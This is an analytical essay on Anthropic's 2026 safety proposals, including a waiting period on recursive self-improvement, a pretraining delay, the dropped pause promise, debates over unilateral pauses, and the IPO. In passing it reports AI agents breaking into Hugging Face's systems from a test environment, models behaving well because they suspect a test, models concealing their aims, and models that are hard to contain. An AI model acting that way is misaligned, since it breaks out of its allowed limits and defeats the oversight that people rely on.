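Such uncertainty is common in AI. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed a low risk. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results.

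After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had its own reasons to want a judge involved. But a right to appeal would give a company much of the same protection, and the government would not first have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

The leak is awkward for Amodei because in June he had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. The text his company was privately giving legislators made that power very hard to use. Anthropic may have thought only a weak bill could pass, but a company's private requests are usually a better guide than an essay to what it will settle for.

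Anthropic said that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it. The November essay also moved towards the critics on the other two points, though it is easier to be strict in a statement of principles than in a bill that needs votes. Amodei suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The value of that power would depend on how much evidence the center needed and how easily a company could get a court to overrule it.

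The principle on risk assessments would require a company to assess a frontier model each time it began training the model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. This would close a large gap in rules that apply only at release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did so from a test environment, so a check before public release would have come too late.

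The principle on embedded evaluators would make September's voluntary offer a legal duty, which Karpf thought necessary. It doesn't address another criticism he cites, from the writer SE Gyges, that METR has too few staff and too little independence to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Karpf also cites a suggestion from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products do.

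Amodei described two methods of pacing. A government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of more capable models until their safeguards had improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei was open to both but preferred the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that solved its safety problems quickly could go faster, while a cap on computing power would treat careful and careless companies alike. The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is much harder than measuring computing power. The biology tests show how hard that judgment can be.

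The proposals came at a better time than his earlier ones. Johnson writes that a voter backlash against AI partly defined November's midterm elections, which gave the Democrats a majority. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority.

### A waiting period for self-improvement

Parekh thought the speed limit was the most notable new proposal, and as far as he could tell no head of a frontier company had asked a government for one before. Amodei pointed out that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme is what he called "full RSI", in which each model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He thought AI might soon be capable of this and that it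 would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to do it.

He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic would immediately try a version with a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presented the difference as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep pace with its rivals.

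The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticised the new essay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new one, he thought he should have said 85 rather than 50. If six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, he wrote, a 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity 84 more days.

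Even that is generous, as he partly acknowledged by assuming that no progress happens during the wait. Researchers can go on working with the previous model. If the new model makes research *k* times faster than the old one did, a wait of *W* days delays the next generation by

delay = W × (1 − 1/k)

because work that takes *W* days with the old model would have taken *W/k* days with the new one. If each model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would cost 7 days per generation, or 42 days over six generations. A 90-day wait would cost 45 days per generation, or nine months in all. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is the effect of all its AI tools together, so the gain from any single new model is probably well below a doubling, and the delay is shorter still.

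The two-week wait also gives staff some time to examine the new model before it helps to build anything, and Anthropic can still use it for safety and security work in the meantime. Two weeks might be enough to catch an obvious fault, but is very unlikely to be enough to detect a model that behaves well because it suspects a test. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants written into law look like a minimum for that.

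### What Anthropic did by itself

Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments and not permanent commitments, according to Parekh. They had reached different stages by 30 November:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access" | Done |
| Dozens of technical staff have moved from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Done |
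| Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems and restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models | Done |
| Anthropic held back full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls | Done |
| More than 100 further staff, including several senior leaders, are making the same move | Under way |
| No general release of new frontier models | In force until the filters against misuse improve |
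| Pretraining of the next model waits from November until January | In force, and longer if safety and security progress falls short |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Promised as an experiment, and may lengthen |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed as a law for every frontier company |

The six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The pause in releases is a separate step with no fixed end. Some reports confused the two. Johnson, for example, describes a six-week delay to a model's public release.

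Six weeks is about a sixth of the eight-month American lead over China. Amodei noted that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice for one of them. The transfers are harder to judge. One hundred people are only 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but probably a much larger share of those who know how to train a frontier model.

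Investors did not seem to consider the delay expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, though, because rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking had been circulating that weekend.

### The promise dropped in February

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise that would have required more than this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's responsible scaling policy had, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Pete Hegseth at the height of the Pentagon dispute.

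Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. The main reason it gives is that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not happened yet.

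Anthropic gave further reasons in the accompanying announcement. It said that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had lost interest in safety. It also said that a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections that the highest levels called for, and cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

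That last reason is troubling. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build the protections in time. It changed that promise because it foresaw that it might not be able to build them, which is the situation the promise was meant to cover.

The new policy does contain two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second applies if all competitors with such models have strong protections, in which case Anthropic will match those protections. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. It is also a likely one, since Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October.

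A "highly capable" model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR found that AI help has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, which suggests that the company may be approaching that point. However, the baselines differ, and Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He appreciated that it had withdrawn its promises openly instead of quietly breaking them.

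Anthropic has since behaved better than the new policy required. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's stock market prospectus to mean that, apart from the embedded evaluators, it would not pace the frontier on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a model. But a commitment is most useful when it is painful to keep, and Anthropic can end an experiment whenever it likes.

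### The case for building AI

All of this leaves open whether a company that fears a catastrophe should be building frontier models in the first place. Amodei's answer comes to four steps:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, and they will do so whether or not Anthropic exists.
2. The danger depends on how they build it and how societies govern it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can pull its rivals up to better practices.
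4. The world is therefore safer with Anthropic than without it.

The second step, his reply to people who see AI as a roll of "cosmic dice", seems right, at least if some way of building safe AI exists. He told readers in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called Anthropic's course between the two a "middle way".

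The first step is true but proves less than it seems to. If Anthropic had never existed, somebody else would still be building powerful AI, but perhaps a year or two later. That delay could matter a great deal, since leaders in the field say they need more time. Any company can also use the same reasoning, and if all of them do, each will cite the others as the reason it can't stop.

There is some good evidence for the third step, the race to the top. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. After Amodei's September essay, OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators.

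But rivals have mostly copied practices that required little sacrifice. Anthropic admitted in February that its danger thresholds had not produced the wider agreement about risk it had hoped would lead other companies and governments to act. Competitors also have less reason to promise a pause when the company best known for caution drops its own promise.

The conclusion also assumes, though the list doesn't say so, that Anthropic's good influence outweighs the extra speed. Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic lowers the probability of disaster more than it raises it. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 30% without Anthropic, and that its example cut this by a fifth, to 24%. If the faster race then raised the remaining risk by a quarter, the chance would return to 30%, and Anthropic would have made no difference. Nobody has measured either effect,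 so Amodei's claim is a judgement, and he has a strong interest in the answer.

Recursive self-improvement makes the balance look worse. Nolan writes that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei could reply that he objects only to the extreme in which no human understands what is happening, and that a company can automate most of its research without going that far. Perhaps it can, but a company that expects to lose unless it keeps automating will find it hard to recognise when to stop.

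Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise is easy to keep, because nobody is likely ever to show that safe AI is impossible. A model can be far too dangerous to build next year even if some future method would make it safe. The policy Anthropic abandoned in February had a better test, because it depended on whether the company had adequate protections for the model it was about to build.

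### Should one company stop alone?

In the autumn, people who agree that AI might kill everyone argued over whether companies like Anthropic should stop building it. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned with safety. If both failed, he wanted to keep open a "plan C", in which the good companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then use the lead to make it safe.

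Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is effectively the same as the openly domineering plans of people who want America to win. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and therefore we should accelerate. Amodei denies that this is his view. Johnson quotes him as writing that the race to the top "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" before others can build the unsafe kind. Still, Amodei's buffer argument is much like plan C, because it also relies on the right people getting ahead and then using their lead well.

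Others argue the opposite on ordinary moral grounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, wrote that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that, so he objects to Amodei making the longer wait depend on his competitors.

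Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers the most practical version of a unilateral pause. A company would stop its frontier training, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move its researchers to alignment and products. If others did not follow, it could resume. Amodei's usual objection, that a company that stops alone leaves the frontier to worse ones, is much weaker against this kind of pause, because the company would risk only a limited part of its position. Irving also warns that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, which is a problem for Anthropic's conditional promises to delay.

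Anthropic's six-week delay looks rather like a small trial of Irving's idea, including the staff transfers. Amodei hoped the delay would encourage other companies to support a larger slowdown. But he still said that pausing AI development entirely was unrealistic and undesirable, and asked only that the field slow down through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

### "Not a safe AI company"

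On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

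Some signers wanted AI to advance faster, and others wanted it to stop. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its words without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of the size of the risk. The statement also doesn't refute Amodei's case for building AI, which depends on Anthropic being safer than its competitors. That could be true even if Anthropic is unsafe. But Anthropic has encouraged people to think of it as the safe company, and the statement is a fair reply to that.

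On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Some were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

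Anthropic's answer is correct, and it supports the essay's case for rules that apply before release. The report also helps explain the essay, which appeared six days later with a pause in releases and a delay in training. But the report casts doubt on the premise that risk depends on how carefully people build AI, because these employees work for the company that claims to be the most careful, or for its closest rival, and many of them think that care has not been enough so far.

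### The share sale

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, calculates that the founders were then worth an average of $26.7 billion each, and the employees $59 million. More than 100 protesters stood outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them.

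The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth would still leave each with about $5 billion. A long pause would reduce both what they keep and what they give away. Someone who sincerely wants to give $20 billion to good causes therefore has a respectable reason to keep the company growing, which may be harder to resist than greed.

Outside shareholders will have less influence than at most companies. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to guard its mission. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can also lawfully put safety above profit. But ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, says experts think the structure gives the company wide leeway to decide for itself whether it is benefiting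 society. Amodei can therefore slow down if he wants to, but very little will force him to do so.

Anthropic's computing bills probably put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. It had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It could easily afford a six-week delay, but a two-year pause would be harder to afford because it would still have to pay for computers it had ordered on the assumption of rapid growth.

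### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics mainly charge that the warnings make the product sound powerful, distract people from present harms, or help big companies win rules that shut out small ones. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three claims clearly false.

His first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Others have risked or given up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

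Alexander also shows that Amodei had these worries before he had a company. On 27 October 2013, a year before he took his first job in the industry, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page conversation. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of laboratories working with an international body like NATO. The idea of pacing is therefore at least nine years old and could not have been invented to sell shares in 2026.

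The prospectus is further evidence against the simplest form of the charge, because if talk of extinction sold shares, Anthropic should have filled the document with it. Instead, the company seems to have said less about catastrophe to investors than Amodei said to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found that the section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, but most of those words concern other matters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that models have become better at concealing their aims. Companies have to disclose risks to investors, however, and Mowshowitz thought that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness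 to pay for safety.

Speaking out and refusing customers have also done the company some harm. The Pentagon dispute put large contracts at risk, and the company warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. The September essay led to an antitrust suit, and the pause in releases gives competitors time to win customers.

Yet several of these sacrifices have helped Anthropic. D'Ancona writes that after the break with the Pentagon, Claude reached first place in the app rankings as users abandoned ChatGPT. In April the company won more praise for withholding a model that was good at finding security flaws. Amodei must know that a reputation for caution is valuable to a company that sells to banks and hospitals.

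The evidence is strong that Amodei believes what he says about the danger. The more serious charge is that his fear does not control what Anthropic does when it conflicts with the company's interests, and the evidence against that charge is much weaker. The private bill was softer than his public position, and the company withdrew its promise to pause before the promise could bind. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test of such a company comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The delay was not yet that test, since investors responded by raising the share price 7%. A harder test may come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work has gone well enough to start training the next model.
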